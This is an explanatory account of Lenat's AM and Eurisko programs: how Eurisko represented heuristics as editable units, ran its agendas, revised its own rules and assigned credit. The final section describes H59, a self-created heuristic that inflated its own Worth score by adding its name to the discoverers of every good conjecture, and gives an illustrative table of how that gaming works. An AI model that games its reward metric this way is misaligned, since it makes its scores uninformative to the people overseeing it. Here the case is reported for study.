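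In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) was not convinced by any of the three existing explanations, which nobody had tested rigorously. The first two concerned the heuristics and the representation. In the third, published that year, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum blamed a lack of general knowledge about the world. Dietterich hypothesized instead that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space dense in interesting mathematics. If so, a brute-force search would take only polynomially more computation than AM's guided one, and the heuristics mattered little. He argued that Lisp did not matter either, because AM very rarely edited the inside of a definition.

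Lenat also thought that the density of useful concepts was crucial, so the two men disagreed mainly about where it came from. The printed run partly supports each view. Most of AM's arithmetic came from composing operations, inverting them, or restricting them to numbers. These steps do not depend on an operation's internal code, and they would work in any language that can run one operation after another. But AM reached numbers through a rarer kind of step, an edit to the inside of Equal, and the rest of the arithmetic depended on it.

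As for the heuristics, discovery slowed at least a hundredfold in Lenat's most disruptive experiment, in which AM chose its tasks almost at random. But one measurement isn't enough to tell whether the slowdown grows polynomially or exponentially as the search gets longer.

Dietterich's best evidence came from Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie-Mellon, who described his work in a 1987 report, *Functional transformations in AI discovery systems*. According to Dietterich, Shen applied a set of operators by brute force, without accessing the internal code of the starting concepts, and produced addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentiation and logarithms, along with doubling, halving, squaring, square roots and iterated exponentiation. Operators that ignore a concept's code could produce some of these. For example, in AM's terms, Coalesce turns addition into doubling, and Invert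 turns doubling into halving.

This seriously challenges the claim that AM's success depended on editing Lisp. But the list contains only operations, not numbers or primes, which are the discoveries Haase thought deserved the credit.

### Cyrano and the requirement of closure

Haase built the first version of his program, Cyrano, from published reports, conversations with Lenat and some hours with Eurisko at Xerox. He kept most of Eurisko's control structure and representation. In a 1986 memo, he wrote that this prototype had reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. It started from operations on sets and arrived at numbers and several operations on them. This is the closest thing to an independent replication of AM from those years, though Haase had more help from Lenat than an outsider would.

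He judged Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. A close fit between code and meaning, which he called "tightness", was necessary for any such search. But he estimated that multiplication was only one syntactic step from AM's starting point and the operation that lists divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. AM's real achievement was to define numbers and primes as concepts, which it could then use in further definitions. New terms also keep definitions short. For example, once a program has a concept of numbers, it can define addition as union restricted to numbers.

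Haase begins by arguing that a fixed vocabulary can yield little. With 100 concepts and an operation that combines two at a time, there are only 10,000 ordered pairs, and a computer can try them all. To go further, the program must combine its own results, but pairing all 10,000 of them would mean 100 million combinations, so it needs heuristics to choose among them. It also needs what Haase called closure, meaning that the process that forms concepts must be able to take whatever it produces as input.

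AM's rule for overlapping concepts has this property, because the overlap it defines is itself a class and the rule can apply to it again. Haase says AM found the primes with this rule, but in the printed run AM found them by looking at numbers with extremely few divisors. His point still holds, because if AM had only noted a statistic about divisors, without creating a concept of primes, it could not have gone on to make conjectures about them.

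Canonize, the operation that gave AM its numbers, lacks closure, meaning that it can do nothing with the objects it creates. It works by trying simple changes to lists, and its output, bags of identical Ts, has almost no structure for such changes to reveal. Haase therefore thought it inevitable that AM used Canonize only once. He suggested that a better version might find that numbers themselves fall into groups, such as those that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, which AM did not find.

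Cyrano's replacement for Canonize creates the classes themselves, such as the class of all lists with five members. It then carries over the operations on lists, so that joining two lists becomes adding two numbers. Haase also replaced Eurisko's records and slots with a network of types, in which the program builds every new concept by combining existing ones in a uniform way. He agreed with Lenat that representation was the problem but chose a different solution.

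By 1987 Cyrano had not got far enough to show which fix was better. Haase still hoped it would produce remainders and fractions, and he wrote that it had not advanced enough for him to learn how to discard unpromising concepts. The closure requirement explains one place where AM got stuck, but Haase had not yet shown that a program that meets it will keep going longer.

Haase kept one of Lenat's original ideas. He believed that as a program's vocabulary grows, its rules for picking out good lines of work fit the new material less and less well, so the program must eventually examine and revise those rules too. Lenat tried to make that possible with Eurisko and its many small slots.

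## How Eurisko stored heuristics as data it could edit

One heuristic in Lenat's 1980 paper applies to anything a program can run: if the results of f have always been numerous and worthless, lower the Worth of f. Suppose f is AM's operation Compose. If Compose has produced many results and all of them were useless, the program lowers the number in Compose's Worth slot. The program can do the same when f is the heuristic "to test a conjecture, draw a diagram", as long as that heuristic also has a Worth slot. AM's heuristics had no slots, but Eurisko's did, so the rule worked on them unchanged.

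A second rule in the paper is that if the results of f are only occasionally useful, the program should consider creating more specialised versions of f. Applied to Compose, the rule might produce an operation that composes a function only with itself. The rule is only occasionally useful, so it also applies to itself. Lenat suggested that one narrower version might require f to have proved useful at least three times.

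Lenat saw no reason to separate metarules from other heuristics. Lenat (1983) argues in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that one body of heuristics can guide every step in building a theory, from gathering data to finding new heuristics and changing the representation. "Unfortunately for my philosophy", he wrote, Eurisko later defined a class of metarules. It kept the class because running a metarule on other heuristics usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. To test a new heuristic, the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts with it. Each metarule could still run on both heuristics and ordinary concepts.

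### Slots as functions

Eurisko's heuristics treat a slot as a function that takes the name of a unit and returns a value. For example, IsA(SetUnion) returns the classes that union belongs to. Another function, AllIsAs, returns those classes and every class above them in the hierarchy.

A heuristic uses IsA and AllIsAs in the same way, even if Eurisko stores one value and computes the other each time. If Eurisko needed AllIsAs very often, it could start storing the value without anyone having to rewrite the heuristics. Lenat wanted the heuristics to stay the same when the way the program stored data changed.

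While building AM, Lenat had found that the program looked up a slot for several reasons. Sometimes it only needed to know whether the slot had any entries, or how many, and sometimes it needed the complete answer, however much work that took. In Eurisko, a request can include the reason for it and limits on time, memory and the number of questions the program may ask the user. The program records a justification with each value it stores, so a value computed from hurried lookups can be questioned later.

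### A unit for every kind of slot

Each kind of slot also has its own unit, which tells the program how to use that slot. Lenat wrote the unit for IsA in April 1979. Its main entries are:

| Slot of the IsA unit | Entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Slot | IsA is itself a kind of slot |
| MakesSenseFor | Anything | Any unit can have an IsA slot |
| FilledWithA | Set | The value is a set of entries |
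| EachEntryMustBeA | Unit representing a set | Only classes can be entries |
| Inverse | Examples | The program also keeps the reverse link |
| Cache | Always | The program stores the value once it has it |
| Worth | 600 | IsA is fairly valuable |

When someone adds "set operation" to the IsA slot of union, the Inverse entry causes the program to add union to the Examples slot of "set operation". Inverse has a unit too, and its inverse is Inverse. The Cache entry could have been Never, which would save some memory but waste a lot of time, or a test that decides case by case. Lenat notes that other languages of this kind made this caching choice once for all slots.

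The MakesSenseFor slot prevents meaningless entries by limiting which concepts can have a given slot. Only concepts that the program can carry out can have a domain (the kinds of input they take) and a range (the kinds of output they give), and only slots can have a MakesSenseFor slot. The unit for IsA also contains a procedure for finding from scratch which concepts a unit is an example of. The procedure runs every concept's definition on that unit and keeps the concepts whose definitions return true.

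Eurisko can change a kind of slot by editing the unit that represents it. The IsA slot, for example, has a Worth, more general and more specific relatives, and a definition, so a heuristic for specialising concepts can apply to it as it would to a set.

### Facts about the record

Lenat gives the example of an entry stating that the size of ships is large. This could mean that every ship is large, that a typical ship is large, that there are many ships, or that a fleet's list of ships is long. It could also mean that the units for ships take up a lot of memory, or that the unit for the set of all ships does. Eurisko has separate units for the set of all ships, the typical ship, and Ships as a kind of slot. Slots that describe the unit itself begin with "My". The MySize entry of the IsA unit, for example, is 500 words, the amount of memory the unit takes up.

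EnergyGun, a unit for a weapon in the Traveller game, has some slots that describe the gun and others that describe the unit itself. Its MyCreator is Lenat, who typed the unit in on 4 June 1981 by editing the one for a nuclear missile. A Creator slot would name the gun's inventor. The unit's Worth is 100 because ships armed with energy guns kept losing simulated battles against well-armoured ones. Its MyWorth, which records how useful the unit has been to Eurisko as data, fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and learned little.

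The My slots take up a lot of memory. Lenat thought them worthwhile because they let heuristics find patterns in the program's own history, such as a regularity in all the units one person had typed in, or in every attempt by a new heuristic to produce examples.

### RLL, the language underneath

Lenat wrote Eurisko in RLL, short for "representation language language", which he had built with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. Greiner and Lenat presented it in a 1980 conference paper, *A Representation Language Language*. RLL describes its own workings in units, which are its records, whereas in most systems the programmer specifies how records behave, such as how inheritance works, in code that the program can't examine. According to Lenat, RLL stores the concept of primes, a heuristic about tests, a metarule and IsA in the same way. A single interpreter (the part of a system that carries out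 the rules) runs both heuristics and metarules, and is itself a collection of units.

In June 1980, RLL's description of itself was essentially complete, but it was still far from being able to modify all its own parts. By the time of Lenat's 1983 paper, every kind of slot in Eurisko had a unit, but only about half of the program's own functions did.

### Breaking up IF and THEN

Each heuristic had its own unit, but at first the unit held one long block of code for IF and another for THEN, and edits to long code usually broke it. Lenat looked through these blocks for steps that many heuristics shared. For example, many of them printed a message near the end. He defined a new kind of slot, ThenFinallyPrint, and moved the print commands there from every THEN block. The commands were shorter in the new slot because the unit for ThenFinallyPrint could hold the details they shared.

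He did the same with other kinds of test and action until no heuristic had an IF or THEN slot any more. When a piece of code didn't fit any existing slot, Lenat, and later Eurisko as well, treated that as a sign that another kind was needed. On average, there was a new kind of slot for every seven heuristics the program found. By 1982, Lenat counted over a hundred kinds that had proved useful.

Lenat reduced the average slot from 60 lines of code to 3 by spreading much of the same information over dozens of slots, so heuristics didn't become twenty times shorter. A heuristic with 40 three-line slots would still have 120 lines, as many as two 60-line blocks. The smaller slots made it easier for Eurisko to edit its heuristics because it could change one slot at a time, and each slot had a narrow purpose.

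Eurisko could also check whether the code in a slot did its intended job. IfPotentiallyRelevant is meant to be a quick test that rules out most heuristics, while IfTrulyRelevant is slower and more careful. Eurisko recorded how long each took, so it could detect and correct cases where the first took longer than the second. Lenat reports that this happened many times with heuristics that other heuristics had written.

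### One heuristic before and after

Lenat's main example is Generalize-rare-predicate, AM's rule for loosening tests, or predicates, that are rarely true. In the old form, and with made-up function names, it might look like this:

```
IF:
(AND (JUST-FINISHED-TASK-ON P)
     (IS-PREDICATE P)
     (ENOUGH-SECONDS 10)
     (ENOUGH-CELLS 300)
     (LESSP (TRUTH-RATE P)
            (TIMES 0.05 (AVERAGE-TRUTH-RATE))))

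THEN:
(PROGN (ADD-TASK 'GENERALIZATIONS P)
       (RECORD-CONJECTURES P)
       (CHANGE-WORTH P 0.9)
       (CHANGE-WORTHS (SPECIALIZATIONS P) 0.5)
       (CHANGE-WORTHS (GENERALIZATIONS P) 1.2)
       (PRINT-EXPLANATION P))
```

This is much neater than the real thing, which would have included the code for many of these steps in full. In the new form, the rule's executable part looks like this:

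| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| If-just-finished-a-task-dealing-with | A predicate P |
| If-truly-relevant | P is true less than 5% as often as the average predicate |
| If-resources-available | 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| Then-add-task-to-agenda | Fill in the Generalizations slot of P |
| Then-conjecture | P is less interesting than expected; more general versions may be better, and more specific ones very bad |
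| Then-modify-slots | Lower the Worth of P by 10% and of its specialisations by 50%; raise that of its generalisations by 20% |
| Then-print-to-user | The rule in English, with the name of P filled in |
| Then-define-new-concepts | (empty) |

The last slot is empty because this heuristic only adds the generalisation job to the agenda, and other heuristics do the editing.

The rest of the unit covers the heuristic's history. Its Worth is 600, its average running time is 9.4 seconds, and its creation date is 1 June 1978. Its one good example is the step from Equal to Same-size, and its one bad example is the test that compares only first items. Lenat also prints the unit for Compose, which has nearly all the same slots, including the conditions and actions. The unit for primes, which a program cannot run, has far fewer.

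Most small edits to such a unit leave a rule that still makes sense. If a program changes 5% to 10%, the rule applies more often. If it empties the print slot, the rule still works but prints nothing. Most of the slots refer to the same P, however, so an edit to one could still make another meaningless. Lenat claimed only that edits now usually gave meaningful results. One of the unit's siblings, a metarule called Generalize-rare-heuristic, deals with heuristics instead of predicates.

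Lenat also defined slots for the complete IF part, the complete THEN part, and a compiled version of both, all in terms of the small slots. The program could therefore run a single block of code and still make its edits in the small slots.

With suitable slots, some heuristics need no code of their own. Lenat wanted a program to recognise that unique factorisation, which is about multiplication, probably matters more to primes than Goldbach's conjecture, which is about addition. The unit for primes lists Divisors-of in its DefinedUsing slot and also in a slot for concepts that appear in good conjectures about primes. An existing heuristic found the same overlap in several other units, so the program added a link that made DefinedUsing a part of the other slot.

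This link works as a new heuristic, which is to expect interesting conjectures connecting two concepts when one is defined using the other. Lenat would have needed two rules for this in the old form. Similar links lead the program to look at the inverses of those concepts too, which takes it from divisors to multiplication. The program also stored the link's justification, to mark the link as a guess.

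### The space of heuristics

Editing heuristics in small steps is worthwhile only if similar heuristics tend to be similarly useful. Lenat's theory rested on the assumption that the appropriateness of an action changes gradually as the action or the situation changes. He knew this was often false and called it a useful fiction. For example, drawing a diagram is a good way to test a conjecture in plane geometry, but it misleads people in real analysis, where a drawing usually shows a smooth curve even if the conjecture allows functions that are nothing like one. Generalize-rare-predicate was useful in set theory and, according to Lenat, worse than useless in number theory.

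Lenat pictured the usefulness of a heuristic as a curve over different tasks. Making the heuristic's action more specific usually makes the curve higher but narrower, while making its condition more specific cuts off part of the curve, ideally the part where the heuristic does harm. He admitted that the curves were a metaphor, since nobody knew how to draw them or agreed on what the axes should measure.

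Because heuristics were units, Eurisko arranged them from general to specific, as it did other concepts. The most general were what AI researchers call weak methods, which apply to almost any problem but give little guidance. One is hill climbing, in which a program keeps making whatever small change improves its current result. The most specific were hundreds of heuristics about particular things, such as perfect numbers or a type of shield in Traveller. Eurisko could run the weak methods, but few produced anything useful, so their Worth was low. Lenat concluded that it was usually more efficient to find a specific heuristic for a new situation than to follow a very general one.

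Lenat estimated that a typical AM heuristic had about 20 blanks, with about 100 possible entries for each, which gives 10<sup>40</sup> possible heuristics for elementary mathematics alone. Nearly all of these would never apply or would do something irrelevant. He expected the useful ones to form a tree about 50 levels deep. But when he, Simon and Bledsoe condensed AM's heuristics, the tree shrank from twelve levels to four, because most of the heuristics in the middle were no more powerful than the general ones above them. In Lenat's example, the advice to smack a noisy overhead projector adds nothing to the advice to smack any device that is acting up, though a rule about where to smack a particular model might be worth keeping.

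Lenat called this the shallow-tree problem, and a severe blow to hopes of having a program create heuristics by specialising old ones. If the middle of the tree is redundant, a slightly narrower version of a heuristic will usually be no better than the original. One of his answers was that usefulness has many dimensions, such as speed, clarity and value for teaching, so a new heuristic is likely to be better in at least one of them. This argument is weak, because with enough dimensions almost any heuristic will be best at something.

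His other answer was to arrange heuristics by relations other than generality, such as which ones can trigger which. He expected some of these trees to be deep, and proposed that a program should generalise or specialise along the deep trees and use analogy to find new heuristics where trees are shallow. By 1982, experiments with AM and Eurisko had led Lenat, to his surprise, to favour analogy over generalisation and specialisation.

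## How Eurisko chose its work and revised its heuristics

Eurisko revised its heuristics the way it did everything else, by working through lists of tasks. A task to generalise a heuristic went onto an agenda like a task about prime numbers or warships, and other heuristics carried it out when it reached the top. The program had no separate learning phase, so what it learned about its own rules depended on which tasks it chose and how long it spent on them.

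Lenat describes one pattern behind all of this work. The program selects something to do, executes it, and then carries out a post-mortem on the result. The pattern has its own unit, and three more specific versions of it, one inside another, run the program. In outline:

```
repeat
  SELECT a topic, such as Games or Number Theory
  EXECUTE: until it is time to change topic, repeat
      SELECT the best task on the topic's agenda
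      EXECUTE:
          collect the heuristics that might help
          set limits on time and memory
          choose a rule interpreter
          until the limits or the heuristics run out, repeat
              SELECT a heuristic
              EXECUTE it, if its conditions hold
              POST-MORTEM: record its time, memory and new units
      POST-MORTEM: record what the task cost and achieved;
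          if it failed, return it to the agenda
          along with tasks that might help it succeed
  POST-MORTEM: review the work on the topic
```

Eurisko worked on one topic for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. A single heuristic was supposed to take about a minute.

### Topics and their agendas

AM kept a single agenda, whereas Eurisko kept one for each topic and started with eight topics. When a heuristic proposed a task about some concept, the program followed links upward to more general concepts and added the task to the agenda of the first topic it reached on each path. A task about palindromes, for example, would go on the agendas for Number Theory, reached through numbers, and Aesthetics, reached through symmetric constructs.

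Lenat separated the agendas because research on a subject tends to slow between bursts of discovery. A researcher who leaves as soon as results become scarce will make only superficial discoveries in many fields, and Lenat expected the same of a program. The evidence from AM was mixed. AM gave tasks a small bonus for staying on the same subject, and Lenat wrote in 1980 that this made the program look more intelligent but slowed it in reaching any given discovery. He reports no comparable test of Eurisko's agendas.

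Heuristics could also reorganise the agendas. If an agenda had more than four times as many tasks as the average, one rule was to split it into about three. Eurisko then used other rules to look for a sensible division, such as a group of concepts that came up often in that agenda's tasks and rarely in other agendas' tasks. When an agenda became too short, the program merged it into those of more general topics. In one run, Eurisko split Games into Traveller and all other games, ran out of things to try in Traveller, and merged the two again days later.

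The user could influence these choices but not dictate them. Eurisko treated a user's request as a task with very high priority, though other tasks could still rank higher, and it gave much more weight to a topic the user had selected. Lenat started the Traveller work by pointing at Games with the cursor, so he chose the general topic and the program ordered the work within it.

### Choosing and carrying out a task

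The reasons for a task can go out of date while it sits on the agenda. For example, "We have no examples of sets" stops being a reason once another task has found some. Eurisko therefore re-rated the top task before starting it. If the new rating fell below that of the next task, the program moved the task down the agenda to match its new rating and re-rated the new top task.

Suppose three tasks have ratings of 700, 650 and 600. The program re-rates the top task, whose rating falls to 500, and moves it to the bottom. It then re-rates the second task, whose rating falls to 620. That is still above 600, so the program starts work on that task. It doesn't need to re-rate the third, because ratings almost never rise during this phase, and a fall wouldn't change the choice. Lenat called this the half-frame problem, after the frame problem, which is the difficulty of keeping track of which facts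 an action leaves unchanged. The half-frame problem is easy because ratings that change almost always fall.

Eurisko next collected the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts, and chose an interpreter to run them. AM had run its rules in much the same way every time, but Eurisko could vary the procedure because its heuristics kept their conditions and actions in separate slots. If time was short, it checked early whether each rule had enough time to run; if the task was vital, it might skip that check. When there were many candidate rules, it could evaluate one condition slot for all of them and use the results to order them. For an impatient user, it might run the printing slots first so that there was something to read. It sometimes assembled a new interpreter for the task.

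Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred a specific rule to a more general version of it, and then rules that were faster, asked the user fewer questions, had a higher Worth, or were older. An experimentally broadened heuristic would therefore usually run after the original.

When a task failed, Eurisko looked for a heuristic to explain the failure or identify what would have helped. It then put the task back on the agenda together with new tasks that might make it possible. The failure counted as one of the reasons for these helper tasks, and if they succeeded, Eurisko raised the original task's priority during their post-mortems. AM had done something similar when it failed to find examples of Compose and went looking for operations to compose. If no heuristic could help, Eurisko put the task back to try again later.

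Some tasks also had units of their own. For each concept in the Traveller work, the program created a unit with a name such as FocusOnEnergyGun. The unit was both a task on an agenda and a record of every time the program had worked on it, including how long it took, what came of it, and what the reasons were. Heuristics could use these records as data, as in Lenat's example of a rule that begins "If most attempts to do X have been slow but fruitful". Johnson wrote that as Eurisko played, the slots recording who had created a unit increasingly held the names of heuristics instead of Lenat's. But a simple count of the program's creations is misleading, because more than a hundred of the units that Eurisko created for Traveller were these routine task records.

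### H12 and the rules that followed a mistake

Lenat's most detailed example of self-revision concerns a heuristic called H12. He doesn't say what H12 did, only that it had succeeded many times. Another heuristic was to try generalising any operator that had often succeeded. Since a heuristic is a kind of operator, this rule applied to H12, and the program put "generalise H12" on an agenda.

When the task came up, many heuristics proposed ways to do it. One of them changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's If-Potentially-Relevant slot to OR, so that the new version, H12', needed only one condition to hold instead of all of them. But that slot holds only the quick first test, and the slower test, If-Truly-Relevant, hadn't changed. H12' passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the slower one no more often. Its quick test wasn't noticeably faster either, so the change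 only made the program do more useless checking.

Eurisko detected this and deleted H12'. It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented H12' from surviving if it had existed earlier. Lenat gives three:

- never replace AND by OR in an If slot of a heuristic;
- never generalise the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

All three bans fit the same failure, so the failure alone doesn't show which is right. They differ in what else they prohibit. For example, if a later task drops a condition from an If-Potentially-Relevant slot, it violates only the ban on generalising that slot. A good result would then be evidence against that ban but not the other two.

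Most of the new rules were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so Eurisko put them on probation. It followed each rule only some of the time and kept detailed records of how each one performed. The program also had to break a ban sometimes to find out whether the ban was mistaken, because otherwise it would never see the result of the forbidden edit. In the end, Eurisko kept the ban on replacing AND by OR and a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test. Lenat doesn't say how often the program followed a rule on probation, how long the probation lasted, or how the variant differed from the original.

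The two survivors are heuristics about how to write heuristics, and the strongest part of the example is that Eurisko derived them from its own mistake. But Lenat gives no figures for what happened afterwards, such as whether attempts to generalise heuristics succeeded more often once the rules were in place. The rules could at most have kept the program from repeating one kind of bad edit. Lenat had noted in 1980 that most heuristics in most search programs were pruning rules like these. This didn't surprise him, since such rules come from past failures, and failures are much more common than successes.

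Failures like that of H12' were also common among heuristics. Lenat reports that "a surprising fraction" of Eurisko's attempts to generalise heuristics produced rules that behaved no differently from the originals, for instance when the program changed only the English description. One heuristic guarded against this by checking, after any generalisation, whether the new concept covered anything that the old one did not.

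### Heuristics that wrote or replaced others

Some heuristics produced new ones more directly. One rule said that if two slots of a unit can hold the same type of thing, the program should write a heuristic that recommends studying cases where the two are equal. When Eurisko applied the rule to the unit for functions, it chose different pairs of slots and got different heuristics:

| Slots the program paired | Heuristic it wrote |
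|---|---|
| The function's two inputs | Study what happens when both inputs are the same |
| An input and the output | Study the fixed points, the inputs that a function returns unchanged |
| The domain and the range | A function is interesting if its inputs and outputs are of the same kind |

These are useful mathematical heuristics, and the rule that produced them mentions no mathematics. But the idea in the top row wasn't new to Lenat, who had given AM the operation Coalesce, which does the same thing. That example shows that the method can find good heuristics, but not that it can find ones that were new to him.

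In another case, a heuristic that Lenat calls R26 revised itself. R26 compares two slots of the same type and looks for a concept in which the usually less interesting slot is the more interesting one. For instance, if a concept's non-examples are more interesting than its examples, R26 proposes a new concept whose examples are those non-examples.

Eurisko applied R26 to R26's own unit, comparing the slot that checks for enough time with the slot that checks for relevance. The time check is normally less interesting, but R26 tended to set off long chains of work, so time mattered more than usual for this rule. The program wrote a new version, R26', which counted as relevant only when plenty of processor time remained before the next task. Eurisko kept both rules at first, but the Worth of R26' rose as that of R26 fell, and the program eventually archived the original.

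R26' was a modest improvement on R26 because it did the same thing at better times. Both versions stayed in the system for a while, so their records could be compared before one was removed. The same safeguard applied to H12' and the rules on probation, since each was a separate unit that the program could delete without harming anything else.

### New kinds of slot

Lenat expected a program to need new kinds of slot less often than new heuristics, and new heuristics less often than new concepts. His 1980 paper suggested that if slots of some kind are large on average, the program should try to replace them with more specialised kinds. It left open what "large" meant, but his suggestions included more than ten entries, or three times the average for all slots. Eurisko's version of the heuristic used three times the average.

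The rule fired during the work on chips. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons explain in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that Eurisko was trying to invent three-dimensional electronic devices. The Parts slot had previously held very few entries, but now it had to list the components of devices with dozens and sometimes hundreds of parts. The program created a task to specialise Parts, and another heuristic suggested ways to divide the entries: by how the program defined or used them, by their topic, by their structure, or by their syntactic type, the form in which the program wrote them.

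Dividing the Parts slot by syntactic type worked because gates, doped regions (areas with added impurities that change how they conduct), channels and wires each had a recognisable format. Eurisko replaced Parts with a slot for each type, such as Gates and DopedRegions. Heuristics that had dealt with parts in general could then have narrower versions for gates or wires. When the Terminals slot later became too full, the program split it into one slot for inputs and another for sets of terminals of which exactly one could be an output.

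The division of Parts makes sense to an engineer partly because of the notation. Lenat and his colleagues had defined the language for describing devices, with separate terms for different kinds of region, so dividing Parts by format recovered distinctions that people had already built into the language. The same kind of fit between form and meaning had helped AM, and Lenat had concluded that a discovery program depends on it.

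In mathematics, Eurisko's new functions often returned the same value every time, returned their input unchanged, or did exactly what the function they came from did. The program added a condition slot for each of these cases. It also created the action slot Then-Conjecture, then two more slots to record how often a heuristic's conjecture step ran and how often it ended in an error. Lenat's 1980 paper already shows a Then-conjecture slot in the unit for Generalize-rare-predicate. Lenat doesn't say whether Eurisko had created the slot by then or later reinvented one he was already using.

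Lenat also described ways of making new slots from old ones. The program could create a slot that recorded something about an existing one, such as how many extreme examples a concept usually has. It could also combine two slots with a relation. For example, if what one heuristic conjectures implies the conditions of another, the first can trigger the second, and a slot called CanTrigger could record that. A hundred kinds of slot give 9,900 ordered pairs, even before choosing a relation, and Lenat acknowledged that many would be useless. Heuristics would have to pick out the promising ones and remove those that never proved useful.

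Lenat's overall average was one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics, but the ratio varied a lot. In mathematics, he counted seven useful new kinds of slot for only eleven valuable new heuristics.

### Duplicates and the cost of testing

Lenat says that Eurisko very often created concepts equivalent to ones it already had, though he gives no count. Duplicates waste effort because the program has to find examples of them and may then make further concepts from them.

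Eurisko checked for duplicates by comparing only the slots that define a concept. If two definitions were lists of conditions joined by AND, the program ignored the order of the conditions. If they were procedures, it could run both on test inputs and compare the answers. Agreement on a sample does not guarantee agreement on other inputs, and AM had once merged two different concepts because all its examples happened to match. Lenat called the method satisfactory in practice but not a solution to the general problem.

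Eurisko kept metarules as a separate class because testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing a concept. It had first defined the class for what Lenat calls mainly aesthetic reasons. In 1980 he had seen no use for the label, because no rule treated metarules differently from other rules.

When Eurisko worked on mathematics, it rarely tried to create heuristics or kinds of slot, but these attempts took up about a quarter of its running time. Testing also takes more work at each level. If it takes a dozen concepts to test a heuristic, then testing a heuristic that writes other heuristics might take a dozen of those, each with a dozen concepts, or 144 concepts in all. Lenat doesn't make this calculation, but it suggests why improving its methods of improvement would be much harder for a program than improving its designs for ships.

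### Edits to the control loop

Lenat originally turned the control loop into units so that Eurisko could improve it. The program tried, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed this partly on the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of models of learning, and gave no examples of the edits or the bugs.

The units also let a user ask why the program was running a particular function and how long it normally took. Eurisko recorded the average time and memory each function used, and how much these varied, so it could detect a likely infinite loop when a function far exceeded its usual range, even if nothing in the code looked circular.

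Eurisko's work on Lisp functions had shown that edits to code succeeded only when the code was in units. The control loop was in units and edits to it still failed, so units were not enough. One difference between heuristics and the control loop is that Eurisko could try out a new heuristic next to the old one and delete it if it did badly. The control loop ran these trials, so a bad change to it could also disable the means of detecting and undoing the change. Eurisko did sometimes assemble new rule interpreters successfully, but each served a single task, and the loops around it stayed as they were.

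## Heuristics that gained credit without earning it

When Eurisko made a bad edit to its control loop, it caused a bug. A heuristic could do harm that was harder to see by distorting the scores the program used to choose its work, while everything else seemed to run well. Lenat gives one clear example in his 1983 paper on Eurisko.

### How Worth rose and fell

To give credit, Eurisko had to record who or what was responsible for each thing. Units had MyCreator slots, tasks had names attached, and conjectures had a list of discoverers. Lenat's (1981) log of a run that March shows a task to find examples of perfect squares, with a priority of 825, one reason, and the tag "CreditTo H7". H7 was presumably the heuristic that had proposed the task.

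Many heuristics could raise a concept's score. One in Lenat's companion paper increases interest in a concept if a normally slow operation is fast on it. Lists benefit from this rule because a program can insert an item into a list without first checking whether it is already there, as it must with a set.

Another rule increases interest in a class if exactly one of its members has an interesting property. Each number has exactly one factorisation into primes, so this rule greatly raised the score of factorisation. It then raised the score again because each number also has exactly one factorisation that contains 1, namely 1 times the number itself. The rule was working as written, but this second fact is nearly trivial, and Lenat remarks that it proved less significant.

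A heuristic's Worth depended on its results, as with R26 and R26', and on the rewards Lenat gave in his morning reviews.

Worth scores helped set the priority of tasks in AM and the order of heuristics in Eurisko, so a high score brought more computer time. An error in the scores could therefore affect what the program did next and what it had a chance to discover.

### The energy gun's two scores

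The energy gun's unit had two scores, Worth for the weapon and MyWorth for the record. Both began at 500, but Worth fell much further.

The gun's Worth score fell because the gun was useless against armour that any fleet could afford. That score depended on ships being heavily armoured, so the gun might have deserved a higher one if armour had become much more expensive.

According to Lenat, MyWorth takes into account how compact the unit is, how little processor time it has wasted, how many interesting analogies the program has built with it, and how often changes to it have paid off. MyWorth could therefore be low for a good weapon, or high for a useless one if the program had learned a lot by studying it.

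Eurisko also drew a mistaken lesson from the energy gun's defeats. It wrote a heuristic that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. This fitted the evidence, because energy guns can't fire at long range, but their main problem was armour. Lenat kept the heuristic because he thought it was good advice anyway.

AI researchers use the term credit assignment for the general problem of working out which of a program's many parts deserve credit or blame for a success or failure. Eurisko could sometimes distinguish between rival explanations of a battle by simulating new fleets that fitted only one of them. With the energy gun, it attributed the result to the wrong feature but still ended up with a usable rule.

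### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created. Its Worth quickly climbed almost to the maximum, which Lenat gives as 999. He and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule they couldn't see what was so good about it. They monitored it carefully and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

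Lenat doesn't print H59's unit or explain how the rule arose, though the unit may be among the files that White_Flame found. Eurisko may have created H59 by editing a rule for keeping records. A rule that adds the responsible heuristic's name to each good conjecture would become H59 if an edit replaced that name with the rule's own.

He also doesn't give the formula by which discoverers earned Worth. The table below is an invented example that uses a simple formula. Three ordinary heuristics, A, B and C, and P, a rule like H59, all start with a Worth of 500. Every heuristic named as a discoverer gains 50 points if the conjecture has a Worth of 700 or more, and loses 20 if it has a Worth below 400. The last four columns show each heuristic's Worth after the conjecture.

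| Conjecture | Its Worth | Found by | Named as discoverers | A | B | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | A | A, P | 550 | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| 2 | 750 | B | B, P | 550 | 550 | 500 | 600 |
| 3 | 300 | A | A | 530 | 550 | 500 | 600 |
| 4 | 900 | C | C, P | 530 | 550 | 550 | 650 |
| 5 | 700 | A and B | A, B, P | 580 | 600 | 550 | 700 |

P finishes first without finding anything. It gains from every good conjecture, while the other heuristics gain only from their own. P also never loses points, because it adds its name to a conjecture only after the conjecture has received a high score. Heuristic A, by contrast, loses points for conjecture 3, a reasonable attempt that failed. At this rate, P would reach 1000 after ten good conjectures, while a heuristic that found a fifth of the good conjectures would need fifty, even if it never made a bad one.

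If the program then prefers heuristics with a high Worth, P will also tend to run before the others. This takes time away from the heuristics that produce results, although H59 seems to have taken little time to run, and Lenat doesn't report that it slowed the program down. The more serious problem is that the scores become less informative. Anyone who used them to find valuable heuristics would have started with H59, as Lenat did.

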